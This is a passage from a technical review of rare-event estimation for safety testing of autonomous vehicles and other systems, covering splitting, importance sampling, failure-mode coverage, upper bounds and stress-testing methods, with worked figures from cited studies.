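Suppose the tester sets levels at positions 4, 7 and 10 for the walk that starts at position 1 and fails at position 10. The recursion for f gives the chance of reaching each level before falling back to 0.

| Stage | Chance of success, P | (1 − P)/P | Average steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 4 | 0.047 | 20.5 | 2.0 |
| From 4 to 7 | 0.076 | 12.1 | 8.7 |
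| From 7 to 10 | 0.079 | 11.7 | 15.5 |

The product, 0.047 × 0.076 × 0.079, is about 0.00028, the same as f(1). With n runs in a stage, the squared relative error of that stage's estimate is (1 − P)/(Pn). Multiplying independent estimates approximately adds their squared relative errors, so the squared relative error of the product is about 44.3/n. For a relative error of 10%, this must equal 0.01, so each stage needs about 4,430 partial runs, or about 13,300 over the three stages. Plain Monte Carlo needs 359,000 full runs for the same error.

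Splitting reduces the number of steps by less than it reduces the number of runs, because runs that start from position 7 take much longer to end than runs that start from position 1. Splitting takes about 116,000 steps in total, and Monte Carlo takes about 894,000, about 8 times as many. The steered walk that swaps the two probabilities needed only about 900 steps. Splitting is therefore much less efficient than sampling from a good proposal distribution, but it doesn't require the tester to find one.

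The calculation assumes that the stages are independent, which is true here because every run that reaches level 4 is in the same state. In a driving simulator, runs would reach a level at different speeds and positions, some more dangerous than others. Only about 206 of the 4,430 first-stage runs would reach level 4, so the second stage would start about 21 runs from each of their states. If those 206 states happened to be unusually safe, every second-stage run would start from an unusually safe state, and the real error would be larger than the formula predicts.

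### Two cars moving into the same lane

In *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024) applied splitting with fixed levels to two driverless cars that move into the same middle lane from opposite sides. They drew six nested ellipses around each car, one for each level. A run reaches a level when the two cars' ellipses for that level touch, and it counts as a collision when the innermost ellipses touch. One of the cars detects the other when they come within a certain range, and may then abandon its lane change.

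Each trial used 100 runs per level. Zaker and colleagues copied the runs that reached each level as evenly as possible to bring the total back to 100. If 12 runs reach a level, for example, each gets eight copies and four of them, chosen at random, get a ninth. If no run reaches a level, the trial's estimate is zero. They averaged the estimates from 100 trials for each setting of the awareness range.

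| Awareness range (relative to the car's own ellipse) | Splitting | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | 1.9 × 10^-4 | 1.8 × 10^-4 |
| 1.63 | 8.6 × 10^-5 | 7.9 × 10^-5 |
| 1.67 | 7.6 × 10^-6 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 2.9 × 10^-6 | 0 |
| 1.74 | 5.4 × 10^-7 | 0 |

The methods agree where Monte Carlo found collisions. The other three estimates have not been independently checked, and Zaker and colleagues don't report how uncertain they are. If these estimates are right, increasing the awareness range by 10% makes a collision about 350 times less likely. A developer could not have learned this from the Monte Carlo runs that found no collisions.

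### Letting the runs set the levels

Fixed levels require the tester to guess good spacings in advance. If two levels are too far apart, few or no runs get from one to the next. *Adaptive multilevel splitting*, which Frédéric Cérou and Arnaud Guyader introduced in 2007, takes the levels from the runs themselves:

1. Simulate N runs to the end, and record the highest danger score that each one reached.
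2. Remove the k runs with the lowest of these scores. The highest score among the removed runs becomes the new level.
3. Replace each removed run with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor up to the moment it first passed that level, and simulate the rest with fresh disturbances.
4. Multiply the estimate of μ, which starts at 1, by 1 − k/N.
5. Repeat until every run ends in failure.

Lucente and colleagues give the error of this method for large N when the score is ideal:

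relative error = √(|ln μ| / N).

For μ = 10^-9, |ln μ| is about 20.7, so a 10% error requires N to be about 2,070. If the tester replaces one run at a time, each replacement multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N, and reaching 10^-9 takes about 20.7 × N, or 43,000, replacements. Plain Monte Carlo would need 10^11 runs for the same error. The splitting figures are a best case because they assume the ideal score, which no tester has.

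*Subset simulation* applies the same idea to tests that cannot be restarted halfway, treating each whole test as one list of inputs, x. The tester keeps the most dangerous lists, for example the top tenth, and makes small random changes to them. As in SPAIS, a Markov chain rule decides whether a changed list replaces the old one. If the changed list is at least as dangerous as the current level, it is accepted with probability min(1, p(new)/p(old)); otherwise it is rejected. The resulting lists approximate a random sample, at nominal frequencies, of all lists above that level. If the tester keeps a tenth each time, estimating a probability of 10^-6 takes six levels. The method works for any random quantity that has a score. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) uses it to sample causal models with extreme effects, which ordinary sampling would hardly ever produce.

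For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 papers on testing driverless cars to 21 practitioners at one large car company. One paper describes a method that learns from real traffic data how often different car-following situations occur, then uses subset simulation to estimate the probability of failure. The practitioners said that they already used similar techniques, and that the main limitation was the large number of quantities needed to describe a scenario. Zaker and colleagues prefer splitting to importance sampling because it has no importance weights that could degenerate as that number grows. But small random changes explore a large space slowly, and a tester still needs a score that can detect danger in it. The practitioners' comments come from a workshop discussion, so they are evidence that one company uses similar techniques, but not that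 those techniques are accurate.

### Why the best measure of danger is f

Splitting picks the runs to copy at random from the survivors, so it treats all states at a level as equally dangerous. They are equally dangerous if the score is f itself and changes gradually. Every run that has just reached the level f = 0.01 then has a 1% chance of failing, so it doesn't matter which ones the tester copies. With any other score, the same level can include both harmless and very dangerous states, and the estimate depends on which of them happen to be in the batch. This is why f, which physicists and chemists call the committor, gives the smallest error. When a run has a time limit, the best score also depends on the time remaining, because a dangerous situation just before the end may not have time to become a failure.

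Adaptive splitting uses only the order of the scores, so a score that is 100 times too low everywhere, or equal to f², gives exactly the same result as f. Steering needs the ratios between scores to be correct as well.

Scoring states by distance to the nearest vehicle can rank them badly for collisions. Suppose the first level is coming within two metres of another vehicle. In 10% of runs, the car does this by overtaking in the next lane, after which it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of colliding. In 0.1% of runs, it does so by braking late behind a queue, after which the chance is 10%. Late braking therefore causes ten times as many collisions as overtaking, and μ is 1.1 × 10^-4. In a first batch of 1,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that the car never brakes late. Even if the later stages added no error, the estimate would then be about 10^-5, eleven times too low. If the car brakes late in two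 runs, the estimate would be almost twice the true value. A score closer to f would rise when the car approached the queue too fast, so splitting would start copying those runs earlier.

*Time-to-collision*, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing, would work better in this case but worse in others. For example, two cars travelling two metres apart at the same speed have an infinite time-to-collision, although slight braking by the front car could cause a crash.

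The estimate is correct on average, whatever the score. With a poor score, however, most tests give a result that is too low and a few give one that is far too high. Lucente and colleagues call this *apparent bias* because the average of a realistic number of tests falls below the true value.

Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre (2026), in *Approximating committor functions*, show a severe case. They simulate a particle that moves randomly over a landscape of hills and valleys from one corner to the opposite one. The easiest route is shaped like a Z, going right along the bottom, diagonally back to the left, and right again along the top. A simple score measures progress along the straight line between the two corners. This score falls from about two thirds to about one third on the diagonal part of the route, so splitting tends to favour runs that head up the hills instead.

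The table gives the estimated probability of completing the journey in each direction, in units of 10^-7, with 95% confidence intervals from ten repetitions of 100 runs.

| Score | Outward | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line progress | 0.34 ± 0.66 | 0.09 ± 0.15 |
| Learned approximation of f | 4.4 ± 1.1 | 6.6 ± 1.5 |
| f from a detailed numerical solution | 5.6 ± 1.0 | 5.1 ± 1.0 |

The straight-line score gives estimates about 16 and 57 times too low, and its confidence intervals exclude the numerical solution's values. The intervals are misleading because the ten repetitions included none of the rare, very high estimates that would bring the average up to the true value.

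### Learning the score from the runs

As with steering, using the ideal score would require the tester to know f already. The tester can instead run splitting with a rough score, use the resulting runs to learn a better approximation of f, and repeat the process with that approximation as the score. Splitting makes f easier to learn because it produces many runs in the dangerous states that ordinary simulation seldom reaches.

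To learn their score, Pigeon and colleagues began with 20 short runs near each corner and trained a small neural network on them. This first network had no information about the Z-shaped route. They used it as the score for splitting in both directions, cut all the resulting runs, successful or not, into pieces of 400 steps, and trained the network again. After four rounds, the network's predictions had stopped changing and the training data contained 60,000 pieces.

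The loop needed only a description of the two corners to start, with no example of a completed journey. For a system that almost never fails, this is a major advantage over methods that learn from recorded failures. But the landscape has only two dimensions, and the training method uses the exact random push the particle received at each step, which a black-box simulator may not output. A tester could instead train a classifier on whether each run ended in failure.

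Lucente and colleagues had tested a single pass of such a loop in 2021, starting from long ordinary simulations that contained a few of the rare transitions. Their method approximates the system with a simpler one, which jumps from a recorded state to the state that followed a similar recorded one, and calculates f for the simpler system. They tried it on a particle in a landscape with three valleys and on a six-variable model of the atmosphere that switches between two wind patterns.

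For the particle, a score learned from 21 transitions gave an error 1.12 times the ideal. A straight-line score gave an error 1.4 times the ideal, so it needs about 1.6 times as many runs as the learned score for the same accuracy. More importantly, the learned score removed the apparent bias. With only two transitions, the learned score's average error was 1.6 times the ideal, and its quality varied greatly between data sets. With about eight, it consistently beat the simple scores. For the atmospheric model, the error fell to about 1.2 times the ideal with 38 transitions.

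These savings are modest because the simple scores were already fairly good. The transitions were also frequent enough for ordinary simulation to record dozens of them. For a car that fails once in a billion runs, ordinary simulation would provide no such data, so the tester would need failures from weaker versions of the car, as in the method of Uesato and colleagues, or a loop that can start without any recorded failures.

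In *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models*, Esclapez, Jacques-Dumas and colleagues (2026) applied the loop to a much larger system, a climate model with about 10,000 variables. They estimated the probability that the Atlantic circulation that carries heat northward collapses within a given time. They started with a score based on the most likely path to collapse, already calculated for this model in earlier work, and improved it using only runs produced by splitting. To make the learning manageable, they described each state by a small number of summary quantities. The new score performed better than existing ones and gave estimates with little scatter even when collapse was very unlikely. However, their starting score was unusually good, since the most likely path to failure is seldom known for a new system.

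A fast approximate simulator can also provide the score. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) uses an AI weather model to forecast where each run of a slower climate model is heading, and copies the runs with the most extreme average forecast. This resembles using a world model to score driving situations, and it requires no recorded failures. However, the average forecast can rank states differently from f. Suppose failure means a temperature above 40 degrees. A state that always leads to 35 degrees has a higher average than one that leads to 45 degrees a tenth of the time and 25 degrees otherwise, even though only the second can lead to failure.

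### Breaking traffic rules

*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) combines adaptive splitting with formal versions of traffic rules. In each four-second simulation, a car travels along a motorway at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 25 metres ahead, while two other vehicles change lanes around it. All the randomness comes from errors in detecting the other vehicles. A statistical model trained on the mistakes of a real lidar detector generates these errors.

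They wrote four rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Evaluating a rule in this language gives a number that is positive if the car has obeyed the rule and negative if it has broken it. For the rule "always keep at least the safe distance", the number is the smallest margin by which the car has kept that distance so far. If a rule joins two conditions with "and", the number is the smaller of their two margins. A monitor updates the number at every step from stored intermediate results instead of evaluating the whole run again. The margin serves as the danger score, with a smaller margin meaning more danger, and each copied run restarts from the first step at which its margin fell below the current level.

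Innes and Ramamoorthy used 250 runs and replaced 25 of them at each stage. They compared the results with plain Monte Carlo and with importance sampling that used either a fixed proposal or one trained by the cross-entropy method. They took the reference values from a separate set of 100,000 ordinary runs.

| Rule | Reference | Splitting | Monte Carlo, 250 runs | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
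| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10^-3 | 8.8 × 10^-3 (± 6.2 × 10^-3) | 1.2 × 10^-2 | 7.1 × 10^-6 |
| No unnecessary braking | 2.0 × 10^-3 | 1.5 × 10^-3 (± 2.1 × 10^-3) | 0 | 7.6 × 10^-22 |
| Don't hold up traffic | 3.6 × 10^-3 | 4.7 × 10^-3 (± 3.4 × 10^-3) | 0 | 4.4 × 10^-18 |
| Don't drive faster than traffic in the left lane | 4.8 × 10^-5 | 3.5 × 10^-4 (± 1.8 × 10^-3) | 0 | 0 |

The fixed proposal, which made the detector miss half of all obstacles, gave estimates of about 10^-8 for the first three rules and zero for the fourth. For the rule against holding up traffic, the cross-entropy proposal produced more violations as training went on, but the estimated probability of a violation fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy conclude that this proposal had learned to produce a small set of very unlikely violations.

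Splitting clearly outperformed both forms of importance sampling. The evidence that it beats plain Monte Carlo is weaker because the two used different numbers of runs. Each stage of splitting multiplies the estimate by 0.9, so reaching 9.1 × 10^-3 takes about 45 stages and 1,100 replacement runs on top of the original 250. If the figures after the ± sign are standard deviations, splitting's typical error for the safe-distance rule was about 68%. Plain Monte Carlo with the same total number of runs would have had an error of about 28%, although all its runs would have been full-length. It would also have had the smaller error for the next two rules. With an ideal score, splitting would have had an error of about 14%, so the margin by which a car obeys a rule appears to be a poor approximation of f.

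Splitting should have the greatest advantage for the fourth rule, since even 2,600 ordinary runs would probably contain no violations. Splitting's estimate was seven times the reference value, but the reference is based on only about five violations. The spread across repetitions was five times the estimate, which suggests that most gave results close to zero and a few gave very high ones.

The fourth rule also caused *extinctions*, in which the method can't continue because all runs have the same score. Copies share their past, so if the margin never shrinks further after the copying point, every copy has the same smallest margin. Innes and Ramamoorthy found that replacing too few or too many runs per stage made extinctions unacceptably common.

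### Choosing between splitting and steering

| | Steering | Splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the simulator | Set each disturbance and calculate its probability | Save a state and restart from it with fresh disturbances |
| What the score must get right | The ratio of f between possible next states | The order of states by f |
| Failure after many small errors | Weights can degenerate | No weights |
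| Failure after one sudden disturbance | Can make that disturbance common | Has no intermediate state to copy |

The last two rows matter most for choosing a method. Splitting is well suited to a car that drifts towards a collision as its position estimate slowly worsens, because the car passes through many intermediate states. If the car fails only when a sensor cuts out at one particular moment, all runs look equally safe until then, and splitting is hardly better than plain Monte Carlo. Innes and Ramamoorthy likewise expect importance sampling to do better on instantaneous errors and splitting on accumulated ones.

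Splitting doesn't require the tester to know the probability of any disturbance. Lucente and colleagues consider it the only practical choice when the statistics of the noise are unknown, or when rare events arise from a system's own chaotic behaviour. Researchers have also used it on chaotic systems with no randomness. Identical copies of such a system would behave identically, so the copies have to start with small differences.

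Restarting can also be difficult if the simulator hides part of the state, because the tester then has to use extra computation to replay the original disturbances up to the copying point. Some of the carmaker's scenarios in the review by Song and colleagues were recordings that engineers could not freely modify, and a recording can't show what would have happened after a different disturbance. A tester also can't copy a physical car in motion. Feng and colleagues could steer virtual traffic around a real car on a test track, but splitting would have required them to return the car to exactly the same state for every copy. A language model's unfinished output, by contrast, is easy to copy and continue.

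Splitting also produces failures that are less independent than they look. In the ideal test for μ = 10^-9, all 2,070 final runs end in failure, but after 43,000 replacements they descend from only about 95 of the original runs. If the start of a run determines which kind of failure can follow, the 2,070 failures give little more information about the mix of failure modes than 95 independent failures would.

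## Missed failure modes and what coverage costs

Steering can miss a failure mode because the proposal is too simple to represent it, and splitting can miss one because none of the copied runs leads to it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses the term *under-coverage* for a proposal that gives too little probability to failures that matter under the nominal distribution. The estimate can then collapse even though failures become more frequent in the test. The usual error calculation does not detect this, because it uses only the runs the test produced.

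### An estimate 44 times too low

In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove a theorem about a system with one random input, X, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system fails if X ≥ γ or X ≤ −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3. The tester samples from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation but centred on γ, as might happen if an early search had found a failure on that side.

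With γ = 4 and k = 0.75, the system fails if X ≥ 4 or X ≤ −3. Failure on the right has probability 3.2 × 10^-5 and failure on the left 1.35 × 10^-3, so μ ≈ 1.38 × 10^-3 and 98% of failures are on the left.

With the proposal centred on 4, half of all runs fail, nearly always on the right. A run at x has weight e^(8−4x), which is 0.00034 at x = 4 and smaller for larger x. After 10,000 runs, the estimate is about 3.2 × 10^-5. The relative error calculated from the sample is about 2%, giving a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 × 10^-5 to 3.3 × 10^-5. The true value is 44 times the estimate, about 2,000 reported standard errors above it.

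The estimate is still correct on average. A run lands at −3 or below with probability 1.3 × 10^-12, and its weight is then at least e^20, or 485 million. These runs account for 98% of the average, but a tester would need nearly a trillion runs to expect one. If one appeared among 10,000 runs, the estimate of μ would be above 48,000, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The theorem shows that this gets worse as failures become rarer. The true variance divided by μ² grows exponentially with γ, but the sample estimate of this ratio grows only in proportion to γ unless the tester also increases the number of runs exponentially. If k is greater than 1, the neglected side is the rarer one, and omitting it does little harm to a typical estimate. The omission is dangerous when k is below 1, meaning the tester has found the less likely kind of failure first.

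Arief and colleagues saw the same effect in a test with two inputs and two main failure points, where μ was as low as 4 × 10^-24. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one of the points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although its reported relative error was below 5% in most settings. Adaptive splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method with two bell curves was accurate, but choosing two requires some idea of how many failure modes there are.

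### Reserving runs for ordinary conditions

The simplest protection is *defensive importance sampling*. The tester draws a fraction ε of the runs from the nominal distribution and the rest from the proposal q, so the combined proposal is

(1 − ε)q + εp.

The combined proposal is never less than εp, so no weight can exceed 1/ε. It is also never less than (1 − ε)q, so drawing a tenth of the runs from p increases the average squared weight of the failing runs by at most about 11%. Little accuracy is therefore lost if q was already good. If q was bad, the test needs at most about 1/ε times as many runs as plain Monte Carlo for the same accuracy.

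A test with capped weights can still miss failure modes. With ε = 0.1 and a million runs, about 100,000 runs come from the nominal distribution. If a failure mode has a nominal probability of 10^-5 and q never produces it, it will appear once on average. The chance that it appears at least once is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes three million runs.

In the example with boundaries at 4 and −3, reserving a tenth of the 10,000 runs gives a 74% chance of at least one failure on the left. Each of these failures has a weight of about 10 and adds 0.001 to the estimate, so even one would alert the tester to a problem. In the other 26% of tests, the estimate stays near 3.2 × 10^-5 and its reported error is still small.

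How much to reserve depends on how far the tester trusts the proposal. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) derives an error bound for proposals learned from data. One term grows with the error in the learned proposal and shrinks as the reserved share grows, while the other grows with the reserved share. A poorly learned proposal therefore needs a larger reserve.

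Methods that use very few simulations can't set aside enough of them for nominal sampling to reveal much about missed failure modes. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* mixes nominal sampling into its proposal and criticises an earlier Gaussian process method for lacking such a mechanism. The earlier method can miss an isolated failure region if its first simulations are too similar. The new method provably samples every region eventually, but it is meant for budgets of a few hundred simulations. If 30 of 300 runs were nominal, they could rule out only failure modes with a probability above about 10%.

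### Several proposals and heavier tails

A tester who knows about failures on both sides can use two proposals, drawing half the runs from a bell curve centred on 4 and half from one centred on −3. About 740 runs are then enough for a relative error of 10%, compared with about 72,000 for plain Monte Carlo. Each extra proposal leaves fewer runs for the others, so covering ten modes equally can need up to ten times as many runs as covering one. That is usually an acceptable increase, but the tester must already have found the modes.

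Another option is a proposal with *heavy tails*, which gives more probability to points far from its centre than a bell curve does. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tests such proposals on a problem with three failure regions. A light-tailed proposal lost the third region as training went on, which biased the estimate. A heavy-tailed proposal was more likely to detect that region. In the one-input example, a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, puts 4.5% of its runs at −3 or below even when centred on 4.

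The table compares the options for 10,000 runs. The last column gives the true relative error, which a tester can't calculate without knowing about both sides.

| Source of the runs | Chance of a failure on the left | True relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve at 4 | 1 in 80 million | 2,000,000% |
| Bell curve at 4, with a tenth nominal | 74% | 84% |
| Nominal only (Monte Carlo) | Practically certain | 27% |
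| Cauchy distribution at 4 | Practically certain | 16% |
| Bell curves at 4 and −3 | Practically certain | 2.7% |

The Cauchy distribution does well here because there is only one other direction to search. With hundreds of inputs there are far more directions, and the share of runs that goes in any one of them can become negligible.

### Counting untested situations as failures

The remedies so far still underestimate μ when the test misses a mode. Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE) instead produces an upper bound on μ by treating a situation as a failure unless the test results show that it is safe.

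This requires an assumption under which one safe run implies that others are safe. Arief and colleagues assume that the failure region is *orthogonally monotone*, which means that if a situation fails, any situation at least as extreme in every input fails too. So if a situation is safe, every milder one is also safe. With two inputs, a safe run at (2, 3) shows that the whole rectangle between (0, 0) and (2, 3) is safe.

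In the one-input example, the assumption holds separately on each side of zero. If the tester has seen safe runs at 3.9 and −2.9, everything between them must be safe. The probability of everything else is 1.9 × 10^-3, a valid upper bound that is only 39% above the true μ. If the tester has never tried a negative value, the whole left side counts as failure and the bound is at least 0.5. Missing a failure mode therefore makes the bound too high to be useful, but doesn't cause it to underestimate μ.

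The method has four steps:

1. Collect safe and failing runs with any method, including one that may miss modes.
2. Combine the rectangles below all the safe runs into one region that must be safe.
3. Train a neural network to separate safe from failing situations, then adjust its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside that region.
4. Find the dominating points of the area that the network classifies as failing, and estimate the probability of that area by importance sampling with a bell curve at each point.

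The last step needs no further simulations, because the program only checks how the network classifies each sample. The network smooths the boundary. Rectangles alone give it many corners, each of which may need its own bell curve. In a car-following test, Arief and colleagues found 5,644 dominating points with the rectangles alone and 42 with the network.

In that test, the car in front changes its acceleration at random every four seconds for a minute, and a standard driving rule controls the car behind. Checking whether the crash rate was below 10^-8 took 1,000 simulations and about 400 seconds, compared with an estimated 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo. Adaptive splitting and the cross-entropy method with one bell curve both gave stable estimates, but these were lower than the estimates from two more flexible methods. Since even the higher estimates could have been too low, Arief and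 colleagues conclude that the stable estimates were too low.

The bound is guaranteed only when the test is orthogonally monotone. Arief and colleagues describe the car-following test as close to orthogonally monotone, so the guarantee does not strictly apply even there. Other systems violate the assumption more clearly. At the crosswalk, a pedestrian who walks faster than usual may step in front of the car, while one who runs may be across before it arrives. The method would then wrongly infer from a safe run with the running pedestrian that the fast walker is also safe.

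### Bounds for a finite number of runs

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound that does not depend on the shape of the failure region. They first fit a Gaussian process to find where failures are likely, and then sample partly from that region and partly from the nominal distribution. If Z is the weighted result of a run (its weight if it fails and 0 if it doesn't), then with confidence 1 − β

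μ ≤ average of Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)ε),

where V is the variance of Z in the sample and ε is again the nominal share of the runs. The second term is the familiar statistical error. The third allows for failures that the sample may have missed, and it can be calculated only because defensive sampling caps the weights at 1/ε.

For the 10,000 runs, a tenth of them nominal, the third term is 0.0086 at 95% confidence. The bound is therefore about 0.0086 even when the test produces no failures on the left and the estimate is 3.2 × 10^-5. The bound is six times the true μ, but it isn't misleading.

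Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million runs, 85% of them nominal, the bound was 0.0138. A standard bound from plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs was 0.0143, and the true failure probability was about 0.0137. The Gaussian process missed some failures, but the nominal runs covered them, so the bound remained valid.

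The quadrotor fails about once in 73 runs, and the method is less useful for rarer failures. At 95% confidence, the third term is about 8.6/(εN), so the bound cannot fall below 8.6/N. Plain Monte Carlo gives a bound of 3/N when no run fails. To show that μ is below 10^-9, a tester would need at least 8.6 billion runs with the new bound and 3 billion with plain Monte Carlo.

No fixed proposal can guarantee finding every possible failure mode of a given probability in fewer runs than plain Monte Carlo needs. If we divide everything that could happen into pieces that each have nominal probability m, any proposal has to spread a total probability of 1 over the same pieces, so at least one piece receives m or less. If the system fails only in that piece, N runs miss the failure with probability at least (1 − m)^N, which is the probability that N plain Monte Carlo runs miss it. A tester can save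 runs only by assuming something about where the failures are, such as that a score learned from weaker agents is roughly right or that more extreme situations are more dangerous.

### Searching for one likely failure or sampling many

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure and doesn't attempt coverage. In the version described in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), a program chooses the disturbance x at each step of a simulation and receives the reward log p(x). It also receives a reward for reaching a failure and a penalty for ending without one. Maximising the sum of the logarithms also maximises the product of the probabilities, so the total reward is highest for the most likely failing trajectory. If the simulator hides its state, the program can choose the seeds of the random number generator instead of the disturbances.

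Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and reported the near mid-air collisions it found to the system's developers. A second version of the method runs an old and a new system side by side and looks for a likely scenario in which only the new one fails, to check whether an update has made anything worse. Lee and colleagues point out that such searches generally cannot prove that no failures exist.

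*Diffusion-based failure sampling* is meant to find the full variety of failures. A diffusion model, the kind of neural network common in image generators, turns random noise into realistic samples through many small corrections. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) trains such models to generate sensor errors that make a car collide with another vehicle at an intersection. In each round, the model generates a batch of error sequences, the simulator runs them, and the model trains on those that came closest to a collision. The method needs no recorded failures to start.

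To check coverage, the researchers spent three weeks on plain Monte Carlo runs and collected at least 1,000 failures in each of four scenarios. The scenario where failures were rarest took 707 million runs. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variety in those failures each method reproduced.

| Other vehicle comes from | Monte Carlo failure rate | Runs that fail: diffusion | Runs that fail: cross-entropy | Coverage: diffusion | Coverage: cross-entropy |
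|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.5 × 10^-6 | 21% | 0% | 0.80 | – |
| West | 2.2 × 10^-5 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 9.3 × 10^-5 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| North | 7.6 × 10^-4 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.48 |

In the north scenario, the cross-entropy method produced nearly three times as many failures per run as the diffusion model but covered about half as much of their variety. Wang and colleagues see this as a trade-off, because a model that tries many different error sequences will include more that turn out to be safe. In the west scenario, even the diffusion model missed more than half of the variety. The researchers could tell only because they had 50 million Monte Carlo runs for comparison, which someone testing with a slower simulator would not have.

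The models took between 16 and 90 hours to train on one graphics card. In the north scenario, they produced failures only six times as often as plain Monte Carlo. The study also doesn't use the generated failures to estimate μ.

In *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino at NASA's Ames Research Center combine the two approaches. Their method, RL-MCMC, uses adaptive stress testing to find one likely failure, then makes random changes to the list of disturbances that caused it. It accepts or rejects each change by the same rule as subset simulation, with actual failure as the level. Over time, this Markov chain produces failures at their correct relative frequencies.

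These failures alone contain no information about how common failure is. To estimate μ, Lipkis and Agogino therefore define a series of intermediate distributions that leads gradually from the nominal distribution to the failures, and add up the changes in log probability along the way. They tested this on a simulated aircraft whose altitude drifts at random and which fails if it drops 15 metres in five steps. The true probability is 9.9 × 10^-12. Using about 10 million runs, the method gave 8.6 × 10^-12, with a standard error of a factor of 1.8. Monte Carlo would need about 100 billion runs to produce one failure on average.

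Their second example is a multirotor aircraft that has to hover within a square. They gave its controller a realistic sign error that causes it to make no correction when the aircraft is close to either diagonal. Random gusts usually push the aircraft off the diagonal again, so it rarely drifts out of the square. Ten million plain Monte Carlo runs produced no failures, while the new method produced a large set of failures along the diagonals.

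A Markov chain can stay near its starting point. Dawson and Fan (2023) also sample many failures instead of searching for one, and in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* they warn that these chains may move slowly between well-separated modes and so give a biased picture. They run several chains from different starting points and begin with a softened version of the problem, in which chains can cross between modes more easily. Neither measure guarantees that a chain reaches every mode. In the multirotor example, the four corners should be equally common by symmetry, but Lipkis and Agogino note that the samples still showed some asymmetry left over from the initial search.

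### A trial on a commercial truck

Most of these methods had been tested only on simple driving rules before Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) published *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. The paper applies two of them to commercial self-driving software for trucks. The trucking company Torc Robotics supported the work, and three of its employees are co-authors. In the simulated scenario, a vehicle moves into the truck's lane on a highway while random errors distort the truck's measurement of that vehicle's position. A failure is a collision between the two vehicles.

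Warner and colleagues modelled the sensor errors with a bell curve that represents the largest errors a sensor would be allowed to have, rather than using measurements from a real sensor. At a distance of 50 metres, the curve's standard deviation along the road is 2 metres. They argue that a truck with a better sensor should be at least as safe as the simulation suggests.

With these errors, a standard academic driving rule crashed in 40% of plain Monte Carlo runs, while the commercial software did not crash in 2,000. Warner and colleagues then trained adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling for 1,000 runs each and evaluated both on 300 more.

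| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs that ended in a collision | Computing cost per collision | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 | −1,491 |

Adaptive stress testing found far more collisions, but they were very similar to one another and much less probable than the diffusion model's, even though the method is meant to find the most likely failure. The difference of about 1,380 in average log probability corresponds to a factor of 10^599, although runs of different lengths are not strictly comparable. Warner and colleagues noticed one reason for the lower probability. The errors have to make the other vehicle appear too far to the left to cause a collision, but the trained program first pushed the errors to the right, for no benefit.

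The diffusion model's 300 runs included nine collisions and ten near misses. In four of the collisions, the truck would at some point have had to brake harder than it physically could. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planning software. These five are probably the most useful result for the developers, but nine collisions are too few to show how completely the model covers the ways the truck can fail.

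The trial shows that both methods can find failures in commercial software when 2,000 ordinary runs contain none. It does not estimate μ. The only statistical limit on the failure rate comes from the Monte Carlo runs, which put it below 0.0015 at 95% confidence for this one scenario and error model. Warner and colleagues did not examine to what extent the simulated failures would also occur in a real truck.

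### Failures outside the test

Better sampling can help with failure modes the test has not reached, but only if the nominal distribution and the simulator include the situations in which they occur. If p is zero for a situation, its importance weight is also zero, however often the proposal produces it. In the trucking trial, the sensor could misplace the nearest vehicle but could not miss it or report a vehicle that wasn't there. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) notes that in most simulation-based testing, the tester chooses which quantities vary without drawing directly on crash records.

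The simulator can also be wrong about the situations it does include. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that some simulated failures are artefacts of the simulator, and that some situations that look safe in simulation cause severe failures in the real system. They propose using a small number of tests on the target system to correct a substitute that is easier to test, such as a simulator. For each candidate situation, they predict the target's behaviour from its earlier tests and adjust the prediction using many runs of the substitute in similar situations. The size of the adjustment depends on how closely the two systems have agreed in that region, so the substitute's runs have no influence where the systems are unrelated.

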